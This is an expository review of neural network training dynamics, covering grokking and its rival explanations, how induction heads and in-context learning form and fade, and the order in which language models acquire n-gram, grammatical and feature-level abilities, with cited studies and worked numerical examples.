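The second frequency raises the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters much more modulo 113, where any single frequency leaves two wrong answers with a score of 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its output raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

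They turned these ablations into two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circular method starts to work. Excluded loss is the training loss without those frequencies, and it shows how well the network does by memorisation alone. Together they divide training into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training set):

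- Memorisation lasts until about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network isn't yet using the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation lasts until about epoch 9,400. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses hardly change. The network is replacing memorised answers with calculated ones.
- Cleanup lasts until about epoch 14,000. Weight decay removes what is left of the memorising components, and the test loss suddenly drops.

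The jump therefore comes after the network has learned how to add. Like most such measures, though, this one relies on the finished network, which supplies the key frequencies, and another seed may settle on different ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) instead add up the contributions of all 56 possible frequencies in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Their measure works on a new run without knowledge of how that run will end, but it still requires knowing the algorithm and tends to overestimate the generalising circuit. Neither measure has a threshold that would predict when the jump will happen.

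### Hidden progress without memorisation

A network can also make progress that its loss doesn't show when it has nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied networks learning sparse parities. In this task, the input is a string of values, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a few of them. The network has to discover which ones. In the main experiments, it got new random strings at every step. The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped.

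On this task, a nearly right answer does no better than chance. If the correct answer is x₁x₂x₃, then x₁x₂x₄ agrees with it exactly half the time. Even so, training does not seem to be a random search through the 19,600 ways of choosing three values from 50. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. The training time also depended mainly on the initial weights and very little on which strings the network saw.

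Their explanation is that the gradient favours the relevant positions from the start. For a single ReLU unit whose weights all begin at 1, the average gradient can be calculated exactly. With five inputs, two of them relevant, it is about 0.19 in size for each relevant weight and 0.06 for each of the others. The gap is much smaller in harder versions of the task, but training amplifies it step by step while the network's answers are still no better than guesses. They prove that this leads to a solution in some simplified setups, and find similar behaviour in many networks the proofs don't cover.

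The largest change in any single weight since the start of training serves as a progress measure. It grows during the plateau, and it distinguishes a network that is learning the parity from one trained on noise. Unlike restricted loss, it can be computed without knowing the solution. The same task produced grokking when the network was trained on a small, fixed set of strings with weight decay.

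### Large weights as the cause

For Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, the delay is the time that oversized weights take to shrink. They measure size by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. A network with a large norm can fit a small training set in many ways, and most of them fail on new examples. Good solutions lie near some smaller norm, w_c. Training quickly finds a bad solution close to where it starts, after which the training loss provides almost no gradient and only weight decay (or some weaker pressure of the same kind) moves the network on. If weight decay of strength γ does all the work, the wait is about

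t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

where w₀ is the initial norm. Halving the weight decay should double the wait. Liu and colleagues found this inverse relation in a small network that learned to imitate another, while the time to fit the training set didn't depend on weight decay at all. Starting with small weights removed the delay.

They also produced grokking where it doesn't normally occur. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. Test accuracy then rose long after the network had fitted the training images. The same approach delayed generalisation less strongly on film reviews, and on molecules it delayed the drop in test loss. For modular arithmetic, they nearly eliminated grokking by keeping the weight norm small throughout training.

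### Efficient circuits, and two predicted effects

Varma and colleagues attribute grokking to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, both of which answer the training examples correctly. Once all the answers are right, the network can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which requires larger outputs and normally larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm. Grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, so the network memorises first and generalises later.

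The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, while a circuit that can add already gets the new sum right. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the generalising circuit needs a squared norm of 100 for a given level of confidence, and the memorising circuit needs 0.1 per example. The memorising circuit then needs 300 for 3,000 examples, which makes it less efficient than the generalising one, but only 50 for 500 examples, which makes it more efficient. The two are equally efficient at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more without changing which is more efficient, so it shouldn't move the critical size.

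The researchers first tested how large a weight norm memorising and generalising networks need. They trained networks on random answers to get ones that only memorise. To get networks that only generalise, they used large training sets and confirmed that over 95% of the output came from the circular method. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to be equally confident, but the generalising networks didn't.

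They then derived two effects that should appear near the critical size and that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. If a network has already grokked and training continues on a subset below the critical size, memorisation becomes more efficient than generalisation again. The network should therefore go back to memorising and lose its ability to answer new sums, even though it has already seen every remaining example and still gets them right. They called this ungrokking. The theory also implied that test accuracy should collapse within a narrow range of subset sizes, and that weight decay shouldn't affect where this range lies.

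All of this happened in networks trained on the full addition table and then on small parts of it. Their test accuracy fell from perfect to almost zero, and the accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided. Ungrokking also occurred in many of nine further tasks, usually at a point that didn't depend on weight decay. Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation, because it typically follows training on something new, and here the researchers only removed examples.

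The other effect, semi-grokking, is a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues say that the theory allowed this but did not strictly imply it, because training might equally well have settled on one circuit or the other. Semi-grokking was also hard to find, since networks take extremely long to grok near the critical size, which varies with the seed. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, and one of these reached 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at middling accuracy before generalising fully, including one that stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before rising to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the six would also have generalised fully with more training, in which case semi-grokking may often be a very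 long pause before full generalisation.

These are still among the best forecasts in research on training dynamics. By the researchers' own account, they worked out both effects from the theory before looking for them, and ungrokking, which involves changing the data, would have surprised most people. They predicted the kind of change but had to estimate the critical dataset size from experiments, because the theory doesn't give it. Ungrokking led to about 70% accuracy at 800–1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. The researchers conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

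### Late feature learning

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to the network starting in the lazy regime, where it first fits the training data as well as it can with its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, the network does poorly on new examples until they change.

In their simplest case, a network must learn the square of one particular combination of D inputs. Lazy learning needs on the order of D² examples, and rich learning only on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants. They predicted and confirmed that grokking is possible between these limits if feature learning comes late. With fewer examples the network never generalises, and with more the training and test losses fall together.

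They also controlled the delay by changing how well the initial features suited the task. On random inputs, they replaced the correct answers with patterns that were progressively harder for the initial network to learn. The network generalised at once on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th, and failed to generalise on the 100th.

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when a developer changes the setup:

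| Explanation | More training data | More weight decay | Larger initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Shorter delay or none | Delay shrinks in inverse proportion | Longer delay |
| Circuit efficiency | Generalisation wins only above a critical size | Faster change, same critical size | No general prediction, though they may slow the generalising circuit |
| Lazy to rich | Delay only at intermediate sizes | Not required, but may speed up the change | Longer delay, unless a smaller output multiplier compensates |

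The explanations conflict most over weight norm. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, with no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased, so grokking doesn't require the norm to fall. They then took the MNIST setup in which Liu and colleagues had induced grokking with large weights, kept the large weights, and reduced only the multiplier on the output, which removed the delay. Adjusting the same multiplier also removed the delay in Nanda's transformer. Large initial weights apparently matter because they make learning lazy.

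This evidence is less damaging to circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself weakly favour efficient circuits. Their theory also correctly predicts that a grokked network can stop generalising when the training set shrinks. The lazy-to-rich account doesn't obviously predict this, because a grokked network has already learned good features and Kumar's account gives no reason for it to lose them. The two theories may explain different things, with laziness determining how long generalisation is delayed and efficiency determining which solution the network ends up with.

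*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports part of this combination. In its analysis, training moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay can trigger or speed up the drift. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal role of weight norm unclear. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found delayed generalisation in linear regression, which no theory of feature learning can explain because linear regression has no internal features to learn. Several different processes may produce the same pair of curves.

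### An artefact of unusual settings?

Much of this evidence suggests that grokking is a product of small datasets and poor initialisation. Power and colleagues saw it mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. To produce it on MNIST, Liu and colleagues needed a sixtieth of the images and oversized weights, a setup they describe as somewhat artificial. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) interprets grokking as a special case of how a badly initialised network behaves in the lazy regime. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), Xu, Ni and colleagues removed the delay by training a smaller, weaker model until it did moderately well, then copying its input embeddings into the larger model as a starting point.

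The objection is right about how common the delay is likely to be, but the delay still matters. Modular arithmetic produces grokking even with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues explain that initial weights of a suitable size for a network with poor representations are too large once its representations are good. A developer facing a new task may not know whether it will behave the same way. The parity experiments also show that a network can make progress while its loss stays flat, even with unlimited data.

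Language-model pretraining is a harder case, because the model sees most of its text about once and has little chance to memorise as Power's networks did. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delays in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they gave each checkpoint some light instruction training and tested it on mathematics, code, commonsense and specialist questions. The whole model did not grok at a single moment. But when they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model learned later. They call this local grokking.

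"Memorised" means something much weaker here than in modular arithmetic. Li and colleagues point out that the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it, because the model has learned from similar texts. A low, stable loss therefore doesn't show that the model has stored the text, or that a general method later replaces a memorised one. They also focus on questions that the model answers consistently by the end of training, which guarantees that accuracy on them will rise at some point.

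Li and colleagues also examined the internals of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model came to process different texts through more similar sequences of experts, and this similarity correlated strongly with benchmark scores. They propose tracking it to monitor generalisation during pretraining with little compute. But they define a memorised text using the loss at the final checkpoint, so a developer monitoring a live run would need another way to choose the texts.

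*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) examines grammar in three much smaller models, of 35 to 130 million parameters. It divides grammatical test items by exposure in the pretraining text, with one group standing in for training data and the other for held-out data. On all five grammatical phenomena, accuracy became high on the "training" items first. This is a delay in generalisation, but it could also arise if a model simply learns familiar constructions before less familiar ones, without a better circuit replacing a memorising one.

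## How does learning from examples in the prompt form during training, and why can it fade?

In-context learning means performing a task from examples or patterns in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Its simplest form is the copying task from the first section, in which a model reads A B C A and has to predict B. During training, a network can first learn a general in-context method that works on tasks it has never seen, then replace it with memorised answers as training continues. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later.

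### How an induction head works

An attention head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at every position so far. It then copies information from the positions whose keys match best. This creates a difficulty for copying, because a key that describes only the token B has nothing in common with a query about A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason the circuit needs two layers of attention:

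1. At every position, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and records which token is there.
2. At the final A, an induction head in a later layer compares A with these records. The best match is at B, whose record is "A came before".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head | Matches the current token, A? |
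|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A came before | yes |
| 3 | C | B came before | no |
| 4 | A | C came before | no |

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. So Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use repeated random sequences to identify induction heads. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

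The rule can also make a model's predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked the loss on individual words in the opening of *Harry Potter*. When induction heads formed, the model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

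Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 before the window in which induction heads form, and about 0.4 after it. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the correct 500th token a probability about 1.5 times as high as the correct 50th. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both large and small models. In all the models with more than one layer, the increase coincided with the formation of induction heads, and the training loss showed a visible bump.

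They may still have a common cause. For example, the model might learn in this window how to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues tested the link with the altered architecture mentioned in the first section, which let each head mix in the key from the position before:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

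Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This change lets a head match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning, the improvement should shift along with them. If they are only one of several causes, part of the improvement might come earlier and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction, and this is the best evidence that when induction heads form determines when in-context learning improves.

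Ablations support the same conclusion in small models. Those made only of attention layers lost almost all their in-context learning when their induction heads were removed. The evidence is weaker for small models that also have MLPs (layers that process each position separately), because in-context learning there could depend on interactions between the two kinds of layer. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and as few as 15 checkpoints, so changes that seem simultaneous in these models may have happened at different times.

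In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching word when the model translated between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal. These examples show that the mechanism can do more than literal copying, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from it.

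### What comes before the sudden change

An induction head has nothing to match until something records the previous token, so the previous-token head has to form first. The time needed to learn this step also seems partly responsible for the ability's delay, because models acquired the ability earlier when the altered architecture gave them the previous token's key directly.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked at the transition more closely in a two-layer network. The prompt showed two items with their labels, then repeated one item, and the network had to give its label. There were five possible labels. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gives a loss of about 0.69, compared with 1.61 for guessing among all five. Then induction heads formed, the loss fell almost to zero and accuracy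 reached 99.99%.

The first layer's role changed during training. By the end, cutting its direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but the same cut at earlier checkpoints increased the loss. The first-layer heads had apparently been reducing the loss by themselves, perhaps with simple word associations, before they came to mainly supply information to the second layer.

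Induction heads seem to form from examples spread throughout training rather than from a special trigger in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples had contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run, although the heads themselves formed abruptly. When the researchers swapped influential examples from early, middle or late training into the window in which the heads emerged, all three sets worked better than random examples. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in that window. This looks like the hidden progress in the parity experiments. It suggests that a forecaster should track how much relevant data the model has seen in total, but the study doesn't give a threshold for predicting when the heads will form.

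### Larger models rely on other heads

Olsson and colleagues measured a general benefit from longer context. Most people who use a language model care about few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several solved examples of a task and then a new question. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that few-shot learning and the general benefit from longer context can depend on different attention heads.

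They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task as a whole. To find function-vector heads, they average each head's output over many correct prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then replace the head's output with this average while the model processes a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task that the shuffled prompt no longer provides.

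Yin and Steinhardt found that the two kinds of head hardly overlapped in the 12 models they tested, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But function-vector heads usually also had fairly high induction scores, so removing induction heads could do damage by removing part of the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while keeping the top heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it a lot.

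This is consistent with the earlier ablations. On Olsson's measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. How much induction heads matter also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but remained above chance. The experiment used the removal of random heads as its control, so part of the damage may have come from losing heads that serve as both induction and function-vector heads.

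Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, as in other studies of Pythia, but function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000, after more than 30 billion tokens. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, while no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

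Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. So far, the evidence shows only that induction came first, often in heads that later became function-vector heads. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop. Yin and Steinhardt leave this for future work. Few-shot accuracy also started rising at about step 1,000, long before function-vector heads appeared, so those heads can explain only the later improvement.

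Under one quite different kind of training, function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training, by copying existing ones, and models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. When the researchers added layers early in training, induction scores dropped briefly and then recovered, and most of the strongest induction heads in the finished model came from copies of early ones.

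### How the data decide between prompt and weights

A network can often answer a question either by finding the answer in the prompt or by using an answer stored in its weights. To tell the two apart, researchers typically teach a network to label items, then test it in two ways. Prompts with new items and invented labels test learning from the prompt, since the weights cannot contain the answer. Prompts that omit the item in question test what the network has stored.

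In the experiments by Chan and colleagues described in the first section, networks learned from the prompt when items came in bursts and many classes were rare. Both properties make sense if learning from the prompt competes with memorising labels. Bursts put the answer in the prompt more often, so using the prompt lowers the loss more. Rare classes appear too rarely for the network to memorise their labels quickly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a race, in which a network generalises if its in-context circuit becomes useful before the network has memorised the training tasks.

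Theorists have simplified the labelling task enough to analyse how the general solution competes with the memorised one. Reddy's 2023 version uses noisy copies of each item, and the network solves it with an induction head. In 2024 Nguyen and Reddy simplified the task further and used the equations of gradient descent to work out how the general solution can appear and later give way to the memorised one. Their analysis takes as given the competition they had observed in experiments, so it explains how the competition unfolds but not why it occurs.

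The number of training tasks also matters. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression. Each prompt contained input-output pairs that followed one hidden linear rule, plus noise, and each prompt's rule came from a fixed collection. Below a critical number of rules, the network behaved as if only the rules in the collection could occur. Above that number, it behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the examples, even if the rule never appeared in training. Other researchers have found such task-diversity thresholds in image classification, modular arithmetic and sequences with random transitions between states.

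### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed that in-context learning could emerge and then disappear during training. In 2023, Singh and colleagues showed this clearly for a labelling task and called it transience. After long enough training, their networks stopped using the general method of copying a label from the prompt.

This reverses the order of grokking because memorising has an advantage here that it lacks in modular addition. There, memorising is no more accurate on the training examples than the general method, and it needs larger weights. When the same tasks recur during training, a network that has memorised them can rule out all other tasks, so it needs fewer examples from the prompt to get the answer right. The general method is simpler and comes first, but it can never quite match the memorised one on the training tasks.

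In 2025, Singh and colleagues proposed that the competing strategies share components, so one can help the other to form even while the two compete. They call this "strategy coopetition". If they are right, removing a shared component would damage both strategies, so the ablation could not show which one the network was using.

Induction heads can't be the whole explanation for transience. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found transience in one-layer transformers, where induction heads never form. They wanted a theory that would apply regardless of which circuit the network uses.

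### Predicting the mixture of two strategies

Their simplest task involves urns of coloured balls. The network sees a sequence of balls from one urn and has to predict the next. During training, all the sequences come from a fixed set of D urns. Wurgaft and colleagues compare the network with two ideal predictors:

- The memorising predictor knows the D training urns and nothing else. It works out how likely each of them is to have produced the sequence, and averages their contents accordingly.
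- The generalising predictor allows for any urn. It counts the balls of each colour, adds one to each count, and uses the resulting proportions.

Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. After red, red, blue, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.70 and the generalising predictor gives it 0.60, so they nearly agree. Now suppose the balls come from a new urn, and 50 of the first 100 are red. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 0.5, but the memorising predictor gives it 0.2 because, of the two training urns, the one with 20% red fits the draws far better.

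The theory treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two:

network's prediction = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

The weight p depends on the number of training steps, N, and the number of tasks, D:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors. The researchers estimate them by compressing a computer program for each predictor, along with any data it needs, as far as they can. The memorising program must include a table of all the urns, so K_M grows with D. The other three numbers, α, β and γ, are fitted. A larger α makes the effect of extra training diminish faster, β sets how strongly complexity counts against a predictor, and γ scales the effect of the loss.

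Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term catches up. With made-up values of α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and a complexity term of 20, the change looks like this:

| Training steps | Loss term | η | Weight on memorising, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −10.0 | under 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 17.3 | −2.7 | 6% |
| 40,000 | 20.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 22.4 | 2.4 | 91% |
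| 62,500 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 99% |

The crossover happens when the two terms are equal. In this example, doubling the complexity term would delay it from 40,000 steps to 160,000. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex and usually also reduces its advantage, so the delay should grow faster than the number of tasks.

### How well the formula did

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of task: the urns, linear regression and labelling items. They trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, mostly for 100,000 steps. They used 72 setups, which differed in prompt length, problem size and network width. For each setup, they did 11 runs with different numbers of tasks and compared the formula with the networks at many points in training. They fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the other 20% for testing.

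The match was very close for both fitted and held-out combinations. Averaged over all sets, the formula scored an R² of 0.97 for regression (1 is perfect), an agreement of 0.92 for labelling and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The weight p also correlated at 0.98 or better with a direct measure of which predictor the network resembled, though the researchers had not fitted it to that measure. An earlier method, which fitted separate weights for every combination, would have needed over 900 numbers instead of three for many of these sets, and it could not predict combinations outside the fit.

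The formula's forecasts are less impressive than the scores suggest. The held-out combinations lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so the test is closer to interpolation than to predicting an unfamiliar run. Each set of runs had only one run per number of tasks, so the results don't show how much the crossover varies with the seed. The formula also doesn't apply to the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well. The complexity estimate failed for three labelling setups, and the researchers fixed it by multiplying the size of the generalising program by five.

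Their predictions about the crossover are a harder test. The formula implies that behaviour should change fastest where the two predictors have equal weight, and it did. The formula also implies that the time to crossover should grow faster than the number of urns. To check this, they trained networks on urns with a decaying learning rate, for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The time did grow faster, but the last two crossovers came later than predicted. The researchers had chosen the decaying rate because it made networks follow the theory more closely. With a constant rate, the shift towards memorising often levelled off partway. In regression, the decaying rate helped after 500 warm-up steps but not after 5,000.

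The theory also led Wurgaft and colleagues to dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues that networks trained on enough tasks only get closer to the general solution, no matter how long training lasts. In regression with 256 and 512 rules, networks still generalised after 100,000 steps. They were approaching both predictors, but the memorising one faster. A task-diversity threshold may therefore partly reflect when the experimenters stopped training. The formula does allow generalisation to last indefinitely if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give practically the same answers.

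Carroll and colleagues explained the trade-off differently, reaching a similar formula from the geometry of the loss surface. They could not estimate the complexity of the two predictors directly, so they compared the formula with experiments only qualitatively.

### Does this carry over to language models?

The formula requires a list of the strategies available to the network, a program for each, and the number of training tasks. Researchers know all of these for urns and regression because they designed the tasks. Nobody can write down the memorising predictor for a web-scale collection of text, and there is no obvious way to count its tasks. Even in a fairly simple task with random transitions between states, Park and colleagues found four strategies instead of two. Wurgaft and colleagues think their method could be extended to cover all four, but they say that so far it models behaviour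 only on the kinds of sequence the network trained on. A developer would mainly want predictions for new kinds of sequence.

Network size is another obstacle to prediction. The fitted β fell exponentially with width, so complexity counted for less in wider networks and they memorised more. A researcher could use this trend to forecast a wider network's behaviour before training it, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted β separately at each width, so they did not test prediction across sizes. For language models, the theory also predicts two opposing effects, because larger models should memorise more readily while more varied data should delay memorisation, perhaps forever.

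The language models in these studies show no general loss of in-context learning. In Olsson's models, the benefit of longer context stayed constant after the first 5 billion tokens, and in the Pythia models few-shot accuracy kept improving to the end of training. The induction behaviour of some individual heads faded, while the ability they had first supported continued to improve. A forecast based on induction scores would therefore have correctly predicted when the ability started but not how it later developed.

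## In what order do language models acquire skills and representations?

Language models acquire many abilities besides copying during pretraining. If different models acquired them all in the same order, a developer could use a finished run to forecast what the next model will learn and in what order. Studies of this order mostly compare saved checkpoints after training, so they show how accurate such a forecast would have been.

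### From single words to longer sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 in some body of text. For "I like my coffee with cream and", a unigram model uses no context and favours "the", the most common word in English. A bigram model uses only "and". A 5-gram model uses "coffee with cream and", which is enough to favour "sugar".

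*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed five training runs of a small model. The model's predictions resembled unigram frequencies first, then bigrams, and so on up to at least 5-grams. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested whether this order holds more widely. It used 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering two collections of training text and three architectures (transformers, Mamba and RWKV). At each checkpoint, the study compared the probabilities the model gave to about 78,000 words with those of n-gram models built from the same training data. In every kind of model, the match with short n-grams peaked early, then declined as the match with longer ones rose. The study also trained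 all three architectures on the same text in the same order, and the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards.

They also tried to reproduce each model's predictions from three simple quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to the words around it. These explained 86–98% of the variation when word frequency mattered most, and at least half of it at every later checkpoint. The fit fell furthest in the largest models, which by then were beginning to outperform smaller ones on benchmarks, so these quantities account least well for the abilities a developer would most like to predict.

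This order would have been an excellent forecast for a model with a new seed, size or architecture, but the timing would not. Larger Pythia models went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of two GPT-2 models went through them later. Counting tokens instead of steps doesn't make the timing more consistent, because the models trained on about half a million tokens per step generally entered each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which trained on two million per step.

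Models also keep what they learned in the bigram stage. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a small set of weights that could make bigram predictions with nearly all the others set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough in every model they tried, from 70 million parameters to a billion. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the set matched true bigram predictions best at around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the model's own output had been closest to them. The model was therefore still getting better at bigrams while its output resembled them less and less. The search can find a moderately good bigram predictor even in an untrained network, so finding one is weak evidence that the model uses it. Removing the set from a fully trained model badly damaged its predictions, which is stronger evidence.

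### Grammar and the output layer

Grammar depends on more than short sequences of words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to choose "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Chen and colleagues found that grammatical ability in BERT appears shortly after the attention pattern it depends on. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports another reason why a model's output can lag behind its internal activity.

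The last step of a language model turns its final internal activity, h, into a score for each token. It uses a table of weights called the readout, which has one row, w, per token:

score of a token = h · w

Training changes both a language model's internal activity and the readout that turns this activity into predictions. A wrong answer may mean that the activity lacks the necessary information, or that the readout can't yet express it. He et al. recorded the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model at training step 1,000, after it had processed the words "The keys to the cabinet". With its readout from that step, the model ranked "is" above "are". When they combined the same activity with the readout from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. Probes also recovered whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's output showed it.

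In the Pythia models, the readout changes most between roughly steps 500 and 1,600. To test whether the speed of this change matters, He and colleagues trained small models from the same initial weights and varied only the readout's learning rate. A higher rate closed the gap between internal activity and output sooner and had little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, at 31 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

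Many of the events that researchers have dated in Pythia fall around step 1,000, and some of those dates may partly reflect when the readout learned to express an ability. He and colleagues point out that this also applies to the attention-head scores in Tigges and colleagues' study of Pythia, which is the main evidence that circuits develop on a similar schedule in models of different sizes. The readout stops changing rapidly after about 3 billion tokens, so the problem mainly affects the circuits that form earliest.

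### Following one feature through training

A feature may point in a different direction at each checkpoint, which makes it hard to recognise. Researchers can solve this with a crosscoder, a small network that they train on the activity of many checkpoints at once. It approximates the activity at checkpoint t, up to a constant, as a sum over features:

activity at t ≈ f₁d₁(t) + f₂d₂(t) + …

Here f₁ is how strongly the first feature responds to the current text. It has the same value at every checkpoint, which keeps the feature's identity fixed while its direction d₁(t) changes. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises the use of many features. The penalty shrinks d₁(t) almost to zero at any checkpoint where the feature is useless, so the length of d₁(t) over training serves as the feature's growth curve.

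*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at widely varying times. Most features also changed direction by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000, so a probe trained on a checkpoint from before then would probably fail on a later one.

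Before step 1,000, the loss fell rapidly although few new features had formed. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the statistics of single words and word pairs, since the loss was approaching the lowest value that a model could reach with those alone. But *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that about a third of the lasting features found at step 1,000 were already weakly active in the random initial network. The burst of new features at step 1,000 appeared again with every additional seed tested, so a forecast of when most features form should carry over well to a new seed.

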